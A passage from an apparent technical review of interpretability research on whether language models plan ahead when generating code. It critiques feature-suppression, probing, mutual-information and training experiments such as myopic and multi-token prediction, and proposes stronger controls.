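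A feature that affects only the next token could then pass the test. Suppose a feature helps the model choose the comma, and "1" happens to be among the feature's top ten tokens. Suppressing the feature removes the comma, which changes the rest of the line, and the "1" disappears. The search labels this planning, although the feature contributed to the "1" only by helping the model choose the comma.

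Two checks could help separate the two explanations, but Nainani and colleagues report neither. The first is to write the comma by hand, continue the code up to `x[`, and keep the features suppressed. If the model still fails to write "1", the features affect that token itself, but if it writes "1", they mattered only for the comma. The second is to test whether the planned token influences the earlier one, as Hanna and Ameisen did for "accountant" and "an" by holding the other features fixed.

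They also do not report a control that suppresses features for a token the program does not need, such as "7". If that also made the model close the bracket after `marks`, the features for "1" would have no special role. The work on rhyme showed the need for such controls, because even random directions had their largest effect next to the output.

### Cases that the method leaves undecided

Nainani and colleagues describe three cases where they could not decide between planning and something else:

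| Task | Next token | Suppressed token and strength | Result | Reason for "can't say" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuples divisible by *k* | `==` | `for`, 80 | The code loses its loop and becomes invalid. | `for` is already in the text. |
| Largest number | `num` | `-`, 80 | The model writes `digits = len(digits)` and then rows of quotation marks. | The output is nonsense. |
| Tetrahedral number | `else` | `(`, 100 | The model repeats "the" without writing any code. | Both reasons apply. |

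Excluding tokens that are already in the text is sensible, because a feature that promotes such a token may be copying or tracking it. But the rule also excludes much of a program, since most names and brackets in a short function occur more than once. In `combine`, the rule allows the `*=` on line three as a planned token but excludes the `acc` on line four, which has already appeared. The remaining tokens tend to be digits, operators and method names.

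The first case in the table shows what the rule can cost. The model was writing this line:

```python
        if all(element % k == 0 for element in tup):
```

The first `element` is correct only because `for element in tup` defines it later, so this is a forward-looking constraint. The study could not count this case because the line above also contains a `for`. The test also came slightly too late to detect planning. By the time the model writes `==`, `element` is already in the text without a definition, so the preceding text is enough to predict that a `for` must follow. Testing just after `all(`, before the model writes `element`, would be better.

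The other two cases raise the question of how strong the interventions were. A strength of 80 produced a clean result in the sorting function but nonsense in the largest-number task. A cluster meets the precursor influence criterion if it has an effect at any strength, and the search tries several, so each cluster has more than one chance to pass.

The strength of 80 also applies to each member of the cluster, so the total push is larger than 80. The sum of 50 unrelated directions of unit length has a length of about √50, or 7, so the combined change at strength 80 would be about 570. Features that promote the same token probably overlap, which would make the change larger still. For comparison, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports an average length of 772 for the hidden states in one of the later layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B.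 A change of this size could affect much more than one planned token.

Their experiments also show that suppressing features together can do damage that suppressing each one alone does not. In Qwen3-1.7B, suppressing any one of three features, associated with philosophy, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder, did not damage a soup recipe or instructions for changing a tyre. Suppressing all three at the same strength replaced much of the content with placeholders. A strict detector found placeholders in 7 of 72 outputs when the three features were suppressed, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions distorted the hidden state by the same amount. Suppressing several features together also damaged the output of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, but in a different way.

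Nainani and colleagues suppress whole clusters to save computation. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's results suggest that a cluster may support general abilities that are not apparent from its shared top token. However, they steered at every position in the text, which is a harsher intervention than steering at selected positions.

If a program stops working after a feature is removed, that is weak evidence that the feature was relevant, because removing an irrelevant feature can also break programs. When Tahimic and Cheng removed the direction of an irrelevant control feature from Gemma-2-2B's weights, the model failed 19% of the MBPP problems it had previously solved. Removing a feature associated with correct code made it fail 84% of them. The difference shows that the choice of feature still matters.

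Nainani and colleagues recognise the problem of nonsensical output and suggest detecting it automatically through repeated tokens and *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable the text is. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's results suggest that this would miss some damage. At some settings, standard checks for loops and short outputs found no breakdown even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level. Checking the probability that the unsteered model gave to a text was no more reliable, because text that had collapsed into a few phrases also passed.

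Some features also passed both criteria even though only one of their ten top tokens was related to the program. Nainani and colleagues think these features represent several unrelated concepts, and suggest a stricter threshold for how interpretable a feature must be.

### Planning and improvisation across 60 problems

Gemma-2-2B solved 120 of the 974 problems in MBPP when it always chose its most probable token. Nainani and colleagues analysed the first 60 of these for the instruction-tuned model. They labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label.

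The method does not find planning in every program, but these counts are not an estimate of how often the model plans. The exclusions remove many programs whose important tokens appear more than once, and a long program has more places where a cluster might pass by chance. Nainani and colleagues found no clear rule for which problems fall into which group.

Nainani and colleagues also applied the same method to verse. They gave the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B the line about the carrot for which Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhyme, and the model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They searched at every token of this line and found no feature that met both criteria.

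They then inspected the circuit for "habit", which had about 26,000 members, by hand. One group of features responded to sounds such as "/t/" and "/et/", and another to words of compulsion, such as "must" and "had to grab". Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last token. The model seems to have combined the sound and the theme at the end of the line, without preparing for the word earlier. This evidence comes from a single couplet, but Jacopin's much larger patching experiment also found no sign that Gemma 2 2B relies on a rhyme plan at the newline.

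Some of the difference between the couplet and the code could come from the structure of code, which makes the contrast less informative. Suppressing "habit" early in the couplet's line did not change the words before it, so the method had no change to count. In a program, one changed token can redirect everything after it, so a feature can pass the same test more easily.

### The base model on the same problems

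Nainani and colleagues next gave the 24 labelled problems to the base model:

| Label for the instruction-tuned model | Problems | Solved by the tuned model | Solved by the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| Improvisation | 11 | 11 | 11 |

All six of the base model's failures are in the planning group. If the failures fell at random among the 24 problems, a split at least this uneven would occur with a probability of about 0.016 (two-sided Fisher exact test). The difference is probably real, although it is based on six failed programs.

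The tuned model's perfect score is uninformative because the sample contains only problems it had solved. The same selection applies to both groups, so it does not explain why the base model did worse on one of them.

Problem difficulty might explain this difference. A problem that needs an unfamiliar formula or a `key` function is harder than one that needs a simple loop, so a weaker model would fail it more often regardless of planning. Harder problems may also lead to longer programs, which have more chances to receive the planning label. Nainani and colleagues do not match the groups for difficulty. A fairer comparison would pair each planning problem with an improvisation problem of similar length that other small models solve equally often.

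They next ran the search on the base model, because its seven successes could mean either that it plans too or that it can solve these problems without planning. They found planning in many cases, along with two ways in which it went wrong.

The first is *competing plans*. On the tetrahedral problem, the base model, like the tuned model, has features that promote "2", but it also has features that promote a minus sign. It writes 1 + 2(*n* − 1), which gives 9 for the fifth tetrahedral number. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the features for the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula.

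This repair is harder to dismiss than a break would be, because random damage seldom repairs a program. But the wrong formula also contains a "2", so features for "2" cannot distinguish the right plan from the wrong one. The correct formula may also have been the model's second choice, which it wrote only because it could not write a minus sign. Forbidding the minus sign at the output, without changing any hidden states, would test this. If the correct formula still appeared, the repair would not be evidence of a competing plan.

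The second is an *incorrect target*. On the largest-number problem, the base model has features that promote "max" and none for sorting. It returns the same wrong answer that the tuned model gives when its "sort" features are suppressed. This supports the view that the "sort" features explain why the two models differ on this problem. The "max" features are weaker evidence of a plan. The faulty program starts with `max_num`, so a feature that promotes "max" just before it may only be predicting the next token, which the definition of planning excludes.

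Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but does not create it. Other findings are compatible with this. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher than their base versions on measures of rhyme planning. Tahimic and Cheng found that features for code correctness in the base model kept their effect after instruction tuning. Their result also addresses a concern about using sparse autoencoders trained on the base model to study the tuned one, as Nainani and colleagues did.

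However, the base model's results can also be explained without planning. Instruction tuning might teach the model to recognise which standard solution fits a problem, such as a closed formula or a sort. The model would then choose a better first token and improvise the rest. Comparing pass rates does not distinguish this from better planning, and neither will the suppression experiments until someone runs them with the first token held fixed.

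### Later work on code and larger models

Nainani and colleagues chose Gemma-2-2B mainly because sparse autoencoders were available for all its layers, and they planned to move on to larger Gemma models. No later study appears to have applied their criteria to code in a larger model.

The closest follow-up, *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), uses the same model. It computes an attribution graph for each line of Gemma-2-2B's solutions to MBPP problems in Python, Java and C++, and trains a classifier to predict from the graph's shape whether GPT-4o judged the line correct. In Python, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.80, while the model's own confidence in its tokens did little better than chance, at 0.51. The classifier transferred poorly between languages, scoring only 0.53 on Python after training on C++.

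The study also includes an intervention on a binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range between `low` and `high`. The model had written `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1`, a mistake that can make the loop run forever. Suppressing one feature in the middle layers led the model to write the correct line.

This shows that a single feature can determine a detail of a program, but it does not test planning. `high = mid` can be correct in a loop that starts with `while low < high` and a different initial value, but the model had already written `while low <= high`, which requires `high = mid - 1`. The mistake came from failing to use earlier code, so correcting it needed no information about later code.

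Work on larger models has mostly used probes. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* used probes on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2 to predict properties of future programs, such as whether they pass their tests, but did not intervene on the hidden states. The next section examines evidence from probes.

Hanna and Ameisen attribute the shortage of causal work partly to how few transcoders are publicly available for large models. They cite recent work suggesting that researchers may be able to trace circuits through individual neurons, without transcoders. A larger test on code looks feasible even with existing tools, because the transcoders they used cover Qwen-3 models up to 14 billion parameters, seven times the size of Gemma-2-2B, including the model that reliably planned for "an" before "accountant".

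## Future program states read from hidden activity

A model's hidden states could indicate where a robot will be after two more commands, or whether the finished code will pass its tests, even if the model hasn't settled on any particular later token. *Future Lens* (2023) tested whether a single hidden state encodes tokens beyond the next one. Researchers have since trained probes to predict how a program will behave later, from a few operations ahead to 50 steps into a coding agent's work. These probes often do better than chance. The model may be planning, but later behavior may also be predictable because it resembles current behavior, or because some tasks are easier than others.

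### A robot's next positions

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on programs in Karel, a teaching language for moving a robot around a grid. Their version has five operations and no loops or conditionals, so each operation takes the robot from one state to the next.

The training set contained 500,000 random programs of six to ten operations. Five pairs of grids preceded each program, showing the world before and after it ran. The text never included the states in between. Given 10,000 new sets of grids, the model wrote a program that produced all five outputs for 92.4% of them.

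Jin and Rinard then trained probes to predict three features of the robot's state from the model's hidden states, averaged over all layers. A short program shows what the probes had to predict:

| After | Position relative to start | Facing | Obstacle ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | same square | north | no |
| `move` | 1 north | north | no |
| `putMarker` | 1 north | north | no |
| `turnRight` | 1 north | east | no |
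| `move` | 1 north, 1 east | east | yes |

Placing a marker changes none of these features, so a predictor that repeats the current state is often right about the next one. Jin and Rinard used such a predictor as their baseline. The table below compares it with their strongest probe, a small two-layer network. Each score is the geometric mean of the accuracies on the three features.

| Predictor | Current state | One ahead | Two ahead |
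|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer probe | 82.3% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| Repeating the current state | 100% | 83.9% | 75.6% |

The "current" state in this table is the result of the operation the model is about to write. The state one ahead therefore depends on two unwritten operations, and the state two ahead depends on three.

The probe is less accurate than the baseline one state ahead but 1.7 points more accurate two states ahead. Jin and Rinard point out that the baseline's accuracy falls faster. They conclude that the model encodes what it intends to write before writing it.

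The comparison favors the baseline, which is given the true current state, while the probe has to recover it from the hidden states. If the probe had only copied its estimate of the current state forward, it would have scored roughly 69% one state ahead and 62% two ahead, assuming its errors are unrelated to how the robot moves. The actual scores are well above that, so the hidden states probably contain information about the future that goes beyond the current state.

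Some of this information could come from the prompt, which shows where the robot ends up. In a correct program with three operations, the state two operations after the first is the final state, which the output grids show. For longer programs, a probe could predict that the robot will be nearer to its destination even if the model's hidden activity does not yet encode a route.

In one experiment, Jin and Rinard replaced the output grids with empty ones and made the model follow the reference program, the random program they had used to produce the original grids. The two-layer probe could still recover the robot's previous state 82.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% in the main experiment. But its accuracy fell to 56.7% one state ahead and 53.9% two ahead. This drop could be due to the missing output grids or to the fixed program, since the model could not have planned operations it was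 not choosing.

A second experiment kept the output grids but again forced the model to follow the reference program. The probes became less accurate, especially for current and future states. Since the reference program and the model's own program usually lead to the same outputs, the grids alone are unlikely to explain this difference. The hidden states seem to contain more information about the program the model would have written itself. But the model always chose its most probable operation, which makes its programs more regular than random ones. A probe could learn these patterns without the model planning ahead, just as a reader can guess the next number in 0, 2, 4, 6 from the earlier ones.

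### Changing what the operations mean

Jin and Rinard mainly wanted to know whether the model represents what programs mean. A sceptic could argue that the hidden states hold only a list of the operations written so far, and that the probe learns to compute the robot's state from that list.

To test this, they changed the meanings of the operations, reran the same programs and trained new probes on the original hidden states. If those states held only a list of operations, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. One version swapped left and right turns. The other reassigned every operation so that, for example, `turnRight` meant "move" and `putMarker` meant "turn left".

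| Meanings | Current state | One ahead | Two ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.3% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| Left and right swapped | 80.6% | 77.6% | 75.6% |
| All reassigned | 76.1% | 69.8% | 65.6% |

The new probes did worse in both versions, which is good evidence that the hidden states reflect the original meanings. In the last row, the gap grows from 6 points to almost 12 as the probes predict states further ahead, but this may not be evidence of planning, because the reassigned meanings also make future states harder to predict. In the original language, two of the five operations leave the robot's position and direction unchanged. After the change, every operation is a turn or a move, so the current state is much less useful for predicting the next one. The robot's new path also no longer ends where the output grids show.

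Swapping left and right avoids the first problem because it mostly mirrors the robot's path. In that version, the gap stays at about 1.7 points at every distance.

A high probe score can be misleading. About a fifth of the way through training, the model answered every prompt with the same program, which repeats `pickMarker` nine times. The robot never moves in this program, so a probe can predict its later positions without any information about the future.

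### Predicting an agent's later edits

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* applies probes to much longer tasks. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run tests. Its record of a task, called a trajectory, is a series of steps, each with a model response and a tool output. The researchers collected 22,714 trajectories from two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 1,231 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks drawn from real software projects.

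After each edit, the researchers tested the program for four properties. They then trained linear probes to predict each property from the hidden states. They report the AUROC, also called AUC, which is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The table gives the best layer's result for the current program:

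| Property | True when | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | The program parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Full correctness | It passes the benchmark's tests | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Partial correctness | Fewer tests fail than at the start | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Regression | A test that passed at the start now fails | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

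To look ahead, the researchers trained a separate probe for each distance from 0 to 50 steps. For full correctness in Laguna-XS.2, the AUROC changed as follows:

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.77 | about 0.82 |
| 25 | about 0.55 | about 0.65 |
| Plateau, up to 50 | about 0.52 | about 0.60 |

(The values at 0 differ from those in the previous table because this experiment used a different test set.) The researchers describe the result as a "latent programming horizon" of roughly 25 steps. In their view, the agent's hidden states already represent programs it has yet to write.

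Their definition of a horizon is easy to satisfy. An agent has a horizon of *k* steps if a probe can predict a property of the program *k* steps later better than chance. By this definition, the plateau implies a horizon of at least 50 steps, the longest distance tested. But a probe that detected only whether the task was easy would give the agent an unlimited horizon, because the task stays the same throughout.

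### How long a label lasts

The researchers label every position with the result of the most recent edit. The median trajectory has 52 steps and two edits, and 38% of trajectories have fewer than two edits. The program often has the same label several steps later because the agent has not edited it.

This effect is strong over short distances. In a trajectory with 52 steps and two edits, each edit falls within the next five steps for at most five positions, so the edits affect at most ten positions. At the other 42, or 81%, the label five steps later must equal the current one. A probe that could read only the current label would therefore predict most of these future labels correctly.

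At 25 steps, the number of edits no longer guarantees this, since two edits could affect almost every position. But the correctness label changes only if an edit makes a failing program pass or a passing program fail, so three unsuccessful edits in a row leave it unchanged.

The current label may be easy to guess. At the start of every trajectory, partial correctness and regression are false because both compare the program with its starting version. Full correctness should be false too, since the agent's task is to make failing tests pass. A probe could therefore score above chance on all three properties just by detecting whether the agent has made any edits yet, which is clear from the preceding text.

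The design of the lookahead experiment makes this more important. To use the same positions at every distance, the researchers left out the last 50 steps of each trajectory. Agents could take at most 100 steps, so every remaining position comes from the first 50 steps of a long trajectory. Many of these positions probably come before the first edit, while the agent is still reading the code. A version that looked at most 15 steps ahead kept nearly all trajectories and gave a similar curve, but persistence should be strongest at these short distances.

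The steep fall in the curve does not distinguish persistence from planning. Persistence would produce it because an intervening edit becomes more likely with distance, and planning could produce a similar fall because a distant edit is harder to foresee than the next one.

The researchers found that a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels scores about 0.50, which shows that the probe cannot succeed by memorising arbitrary labels. But shuffling removes every real relation between the hidden states and the labels, including those due to persistence and task difficulty, so this check does not rule out either explanation.

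A stronger test would compare the probe with a baseline like Jin and Rinard's, which predicts from the current label and the step number. It could also score the probe only at positions where the label later changes. If the probe could predict, before an edit, whether that edit would repair the program, the label's persistence could not explain its success.

The well-formedness results suggest that some probes rely on shallow cues. On SWE-bench Pro, the probe for Laguna-XS.2 already scored 0.76 after the first layer, and no layer exceeded 0.78. A single layer is unlikely to compute whether a program compiles. It could more easily identify the project's programming language, which varies in SWE-bench Pro but is always Python in SWE-bench Verified. Well-formedness probes trained on one benchmark scored close to chance on the other.

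The probes for full and partial correctness transferred better. At their best layers, they scored between 0.63 and 0.78 on the other benchmark for full correctness, and slightly lower in one case for partial correctness. They therefore did not depend on the details of one benchmark, but probes that picked up only a general sense of how well the work is going, or how hard the task is, could transfer just as well.

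### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Persistence explains the plateau less well than the initial fall, because many agents will have edited their programs 50 steps later. Task difficulty is a more natural explanation for the plateau. If a hidden state indicates that a task is easy, it also indicates that the program will probably be correct later, however many steps ahead the probe predicts. The researchers put all trajectories for a task in either the training data or the test data, so a probe could not recognise a test task from training, but it could still recognise easy tasks in general.

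Before a model writes any code, its hidden states contain information about whether that code will be correct. Di Cicco (*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, 2026) gave 444 programming problems of varying difficulty to Qwen3-4B and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. The model solved about 40% of the problems at its first attempt. A linear probe on the hidden states predicted which problems it would solve with an AUROC of 0.881.

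Longer prompts tend to describe harder problems, so Di Cicco removed the part of each hidden state that prompt length could linearly predict. The probe still scored 0.842, compared with 0.657 for length alone, so the result depends on more than length. However, Di Cicco did not control for difficulty itself. The model also attempted each problem only once, so the data cannot show whether the probe predicted if that attempt would succeed or the model's general chance of solving the problem.

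Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, sampled ten programs for each problem and calculated the AUROC in two ways. The pooled score compares programs across all problems, so a probe can do well by recognising easy problems. The within-problem score compares only correct and incorrect programs for the same problem, which removes that advantage.

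| Where the probe reads | Qwen3-Coder, pooled | Qwen3-Coder, within problem | gpt-oss-20b, pooled | gpt-oss-20b, within problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| End of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |

The within-problem scores at the end of the prompt had to be close to chance, because all ten programs follow the same prompt and so share the same hidden state there. In the pooled scores for Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem did almost as well as one given the whole program. Campos and colleagues conclude that much of what such probes predict depends on the problem rather than the particular program. For gpt-oss-20b, however, including the code helped considerably.

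*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) supports this explanation. Its linear probes used hidden states from before the model began its answer to predict both how hard people find a problem and how often the model solves it. They outperformed predictors based on the problem's length or wording. Difficulty for people was easier to predict from the hidden states than the model's own success rate.

None of this excludes planning. A model that had already chosen the right algorithm by the end of the prompt would also be more likely to solve the problem, and a pooled score cannot distinguish this from recognising an easy problem. Predicting something about the program's content would be more informative. For example, a researcher could test whether a probe can predict which of two equally good solutions the model will write.

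The agent experiment could use a within-task comparison like the one by Campos and colleagues, because it includes up to ten trajectories for each task. These trajectories diverge after the first few steps, so their hidden states differ and a probe could score above chance within a task. If a probe could predict which trajectories for the same task would later succeed, task difficulty would not explain its accuracy. The comparison would still have to account for what each agent had already done, since one agent may have found the relevant file earlier than another.

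Once the code is written, hidden states contain some information about whether it is correct, beyond how difficult the task is. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a direction in the hidden states identified the correct program among four candidates for the same task in 41% to 63% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing.

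However, that signal is fragile. Ribeiro and colleagues tried different ways of finding the direction, and no single configuration worked best. They also trained it on pairs of programs that differed only in the change that caused the bug. The resulting direction separated such pairs with high accuracy on one benchmark, but it was no better at ranking programs written by models. Even a probe for the correctness of existing code may therefore detect something narrower than correctness.

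### Whether the model uses the information

The researchers who probed coding agents acknowledge that their probes do not provide causal evidence and leave steering experiments to later work. The causal tests on Gemma-2-2B covered particular later tokens, not properties of the finished program.

In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), a probe could predict a problem's difficulty from the hidden states at every layer of a reasoning model. Pushing a Qwen model's hidden states along the probe's direction changed the probe's predictions in later layers, but it did not change how long the model reasoned, which should depend on difficulty. The model may still use difficulty in some other way.

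*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied code correctness in six diffusion language models, which repeatedly revise a partly hidden text instead of writing from left to right. Probes could distinguish attempts that passed their tests from those that failed. Adding a probe's direction to the hidden states did not reliably improve the code, but subtracting it made the code worse. As with Gemma-2-2B, this harm is only weak evidence that the models normally use the direction to write correct code.

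If a hidden state in a coding agent represents a later repair, steering that state should change both the repair and the steps that prepare for it, such as which files the agent opens. A change in the success rate alone would not be enough to show this. The test would be like changing "accountant" and seeing the article before it change too.

### Measuring the horizon without a probe

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured lookahead in a way that does not require training a probe to predict the future. They used *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

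*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / ( *p*(*a*) *p*(*b*) ) ]

The sum covers every combination of values, and the result is zero if the variables are independent. Here *A* summarises the hidden states up to the point where the model starts writing, and *B* summarises the final hidden state from which the model chooses a later token.

Hidden states contain too many numbers to estimate this directly, so the researchers trained a network to compress them into a small set of codes. In one task, the network reduced an average of 135,168 numbers to one of 256 codes. The researchers then counted how often each early code occurred with each later one.

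They applied the method to small transformers trained for the study. One task was to continue strings from an artificial grammar, where mostly local rules determine which symbols can come next. The mutual information was highest for the next token and fell to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later.

The other task was to find a path through a network of numbered points. A simplified prompt might list the connections `1 7`, `7 5`, `5 2`, `1 3`, `3 4` and `4 9`, and ask for a path from 1 to 2. The right answer is `1 7 5 2`. Both 7 and 3 are possible first moves, but only 7 leads to 2. The correct first move therefore depends on what comes later in the path, much like the starting value in `combine` depends on later code.

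For short paths in this task, the early hidden states contained more information about the second point after the start than about the first, so the mutual information did not fall steadily with distance. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might. In the example, it would find that 5 connects to 2, then that 7 connects to 5, and so choose 7.

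Another experiment tested whether the model represents paths it does not take. Each graph had two correct paths and at least one decoy that started in the same place but never reached the goal. With ordinary next-token training, the early hidden states shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with a decoy when paths were short, and 1.45 times as much when paths were long. The models found a correct path 92% of the time on the short task and 60% on the long one.

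Since the prompt lists the connections for both kinds of path, this difference suggests that the model had done some computation to distinguish them before it started writing. But a simple cue might explain part of the difference, because the last point before the goal appears next to the goal's number in the prompt.

The researchers also tried probes on the grammar task with a larger model. These probes predicted the next token well but gave no clear picture further ahead, and the researchers call the results inconclusive. They distrust probe errors in general because a probe makes no mistakes on a target that never changes, even when the hidden state contains no information about it. A probe's error therefore depends partly on how much its target varies. AUROC avoids this problem by comparing positive cases with negative ones, but it does not remove the effects of persistence or difficulty.

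Mutual information can be high because the prompt determines the answer, even if the model has not worked it out in advance. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat it as a direct measure of planning, and they compare values only within the same experiment. They did not change the hidden states to test whether information about 5 causes the model to choose 7.

The study's main finding is that the planning horizon depends on the task, which is a reason to doubt that a single number, such as 25 steps, could describe a coding agent. None of the tasks involved code, but programs contain similar problems. Closing a bracket resembles the grammar task, and choosing a starting value without a helpful prompt is closer to path-finding.

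## Adding or removing lookahead and measuring the code

Researchers can change how much lookahead a model has and measure the code it writes, instead of reading its hidden states. If code generation depends on lookahead, adding it should help and removing it should hurt. The type checker described earlier added lookahead from outside the model. Other researchers have changed how models learn or given them written plans.

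### Removing the reward for preparation

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked why hidden states often contain information that is useful several tokens later. They considered two explanations:

- *Pre-caching* means that the model computes something because later positions will need it, even if it does not help to predict the next token.
- *Breadcrumbs* means that the model computes only what helps with the next token, and later positions happen to benefit from it too.

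Ordinary training can produce both. A model learns by adjusting its weights in the direction that reduces its errors, and this direction, the gradient, is a sum over pairs of positions:

∇ℓ = Σ ∂ℓ*ⱼ* / ∂θ*ᵢ*, summed over all positions *i* ≤ *j*

Here ℓ*ⱼ* is the prediction error at position *j*, and θ*ᵢ* denotes the weights as used at position *i*. The terms with *i* = *j* train the computation at each position to improve its own next-token prediction, while those with *i* < *j* train it to improve predictions at later positions, which encourages pre-caching.

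*Myopic training* drops the terms with *i* < *j*. The model can still attend to earlier hidden states, but training no longer adjusts them to be more useful later. Wu and colleagues call the resulting increase in error the *myopia gap*.

They first built a task in which pre-caching should matter. The model reads a series of random numbers and sometimes has to output the sum of sin(10*x) over the previous ten. The easy method is to compute and store each sine when its number arrives, even though the sine isn't useful until later. Probes detected the sines after the first layer of an ordinary two-layer transformer, which had an error below 0.1. Myopic models had errors of 0.97 to 1.26, compared with 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

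Multiplication gave a similar result. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, an ordinary model was right 99% of the time and a myopic one 26%. Wu and colleagues also padded numbers of up to five digits with extra zeros. This helped the ordinary model, which probably used the additional positions for computation, but hurt the myopic model, whose accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%.

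The effect on ordinary language was much smaller. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 had a cross-entropy loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so breadcrumbs account for most of the benefit of context in a model of this size. In Pythia models, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Those models had already gone through ordinary training, so part of their gap may come from switching training methods.

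Wu and colleagues did not test code generation. Their Pythia experiments used the Pile, which includes source code, but they reported one loss for the whole collection and scores on ordinary-language benchmarks. The training sequences were also only 64 tokens long, about the length of one short function.

### What a myopic coding model could show

No one appears to have trained a myopic model since then and measured the programs it writes. Even if someone did, a small myopia gap on code would not rule out planning. Suppose that at the `=` on line two of `combine`, a model represents the upcoming `*=` and uses that to choose `1`. The representation helps predict the next token, so myopic training would reward it. The model would lose only the preparation at earlier positions that this step relied on.

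A large gap would not establish planning either. Storing a variable's value in case a later line uses it is pre-caching, but it does not fix what that line will be.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) gives an example of how myopic training can damage a model's ability to look back. The task was to find which tokens had most often followed the letter "A" earlier in the text. One layer has to record, at each token, which token came before it, and the next layer uses that record. The record doesn't help predict the next token in the first part of the text, so myopic models never learned the task. Code depends heavily on such lookups, so a myopic coding model might fail because it loses track of names.

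Rofin and colleagues also show that myopic training does not remove every feature that is useless for predicting the next token. A transformer uses the same weights at all positions, so if a feature helps predict the next token at one position, the model tends to compute it at others too. They call this *circuit sharing*. Information about later code could therefore be present at an early position even though training did not reward the model for computing it there.

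They then applied their analysis to a pretrained language model. Features with extremely high or low influence on future tokens tended to relate to formal domains such as code. This is the closest the follow-up work comes to addressing whether code generation requires planning, and the evidence is mixed. Some code features seem to serve mainly later tokens, while others hardly affect them.

Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, did the opposite by giving models more room to prepare. They inserted an extra position after each token and had the model predict the next token there. Later positions can always read the hidden states of the original tokens, but can read those of the extra positions only within a window of 64. The original tokens can therefore specialise in storing what later positions need.

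In models with about 1.7 billion parameters, using an extra position to separate predicting the next token from preparing for later ones raised average accuracy on five language benchmarks from 63.2% to 66.3%. A control model that used the extra position for both jobs reached 64.8%, which suggests that the two jobs compete for the same hidden state. Monea and colleagues trained on educational web pages and did not test code, so it is unknown whether programs would benefit more than prose.

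### Training on several tokens at once

A more common way to encourage lookahead is *multi-token prediction*, in which the model has to predict several future tokens from each position. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, used this loss:

*L*ₙ = −Σ*ₜ* Σ*ᵢ* log *P*(*x*ₜ₊*ᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ), with *i* running from 1 to *n*

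With *n* = 1 this is ordinary training. For larger *n*, the model has one shared body and a separate output head for each distance. Gloeckle and colleagues removed layers from the body to make up for the added heads, so the models they compared had the same number of parameters. The model can generate code with only the next-token head, and any improvement then has to come from the shared body.

They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of code. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt.

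| Tokens predicted | MBPP | HumanEval | APPS, introductory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 22.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 24.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 31.9 | 20.6 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 30.7 | 20.0 | 3.5 |

Predicting four tokens was best on MBPP and HumanEval but worst on APPS, where all the scores were low. After training on a trillion tokens, the four-token model still beat the next-token model on MBPP, by 43.1% to 40.7%, but the two tied on HumanEval. Multi-token training made the smallest models worse, while a 13-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 17% more MBPP problems and 12% more HumanEval problems than a next-token model of the same size.

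These gains are evidence that training on later tokens can improve code, but the lookahead is short. At the `=` in `combine`, a four-token loss covers only `1`, `for`, `n` and `in`, even if line breaks are not counted as tokens, so it never directly rewards the model for representing `*=` at that point. If multi-token training improves the choice of starting values, it must do so indirectly.

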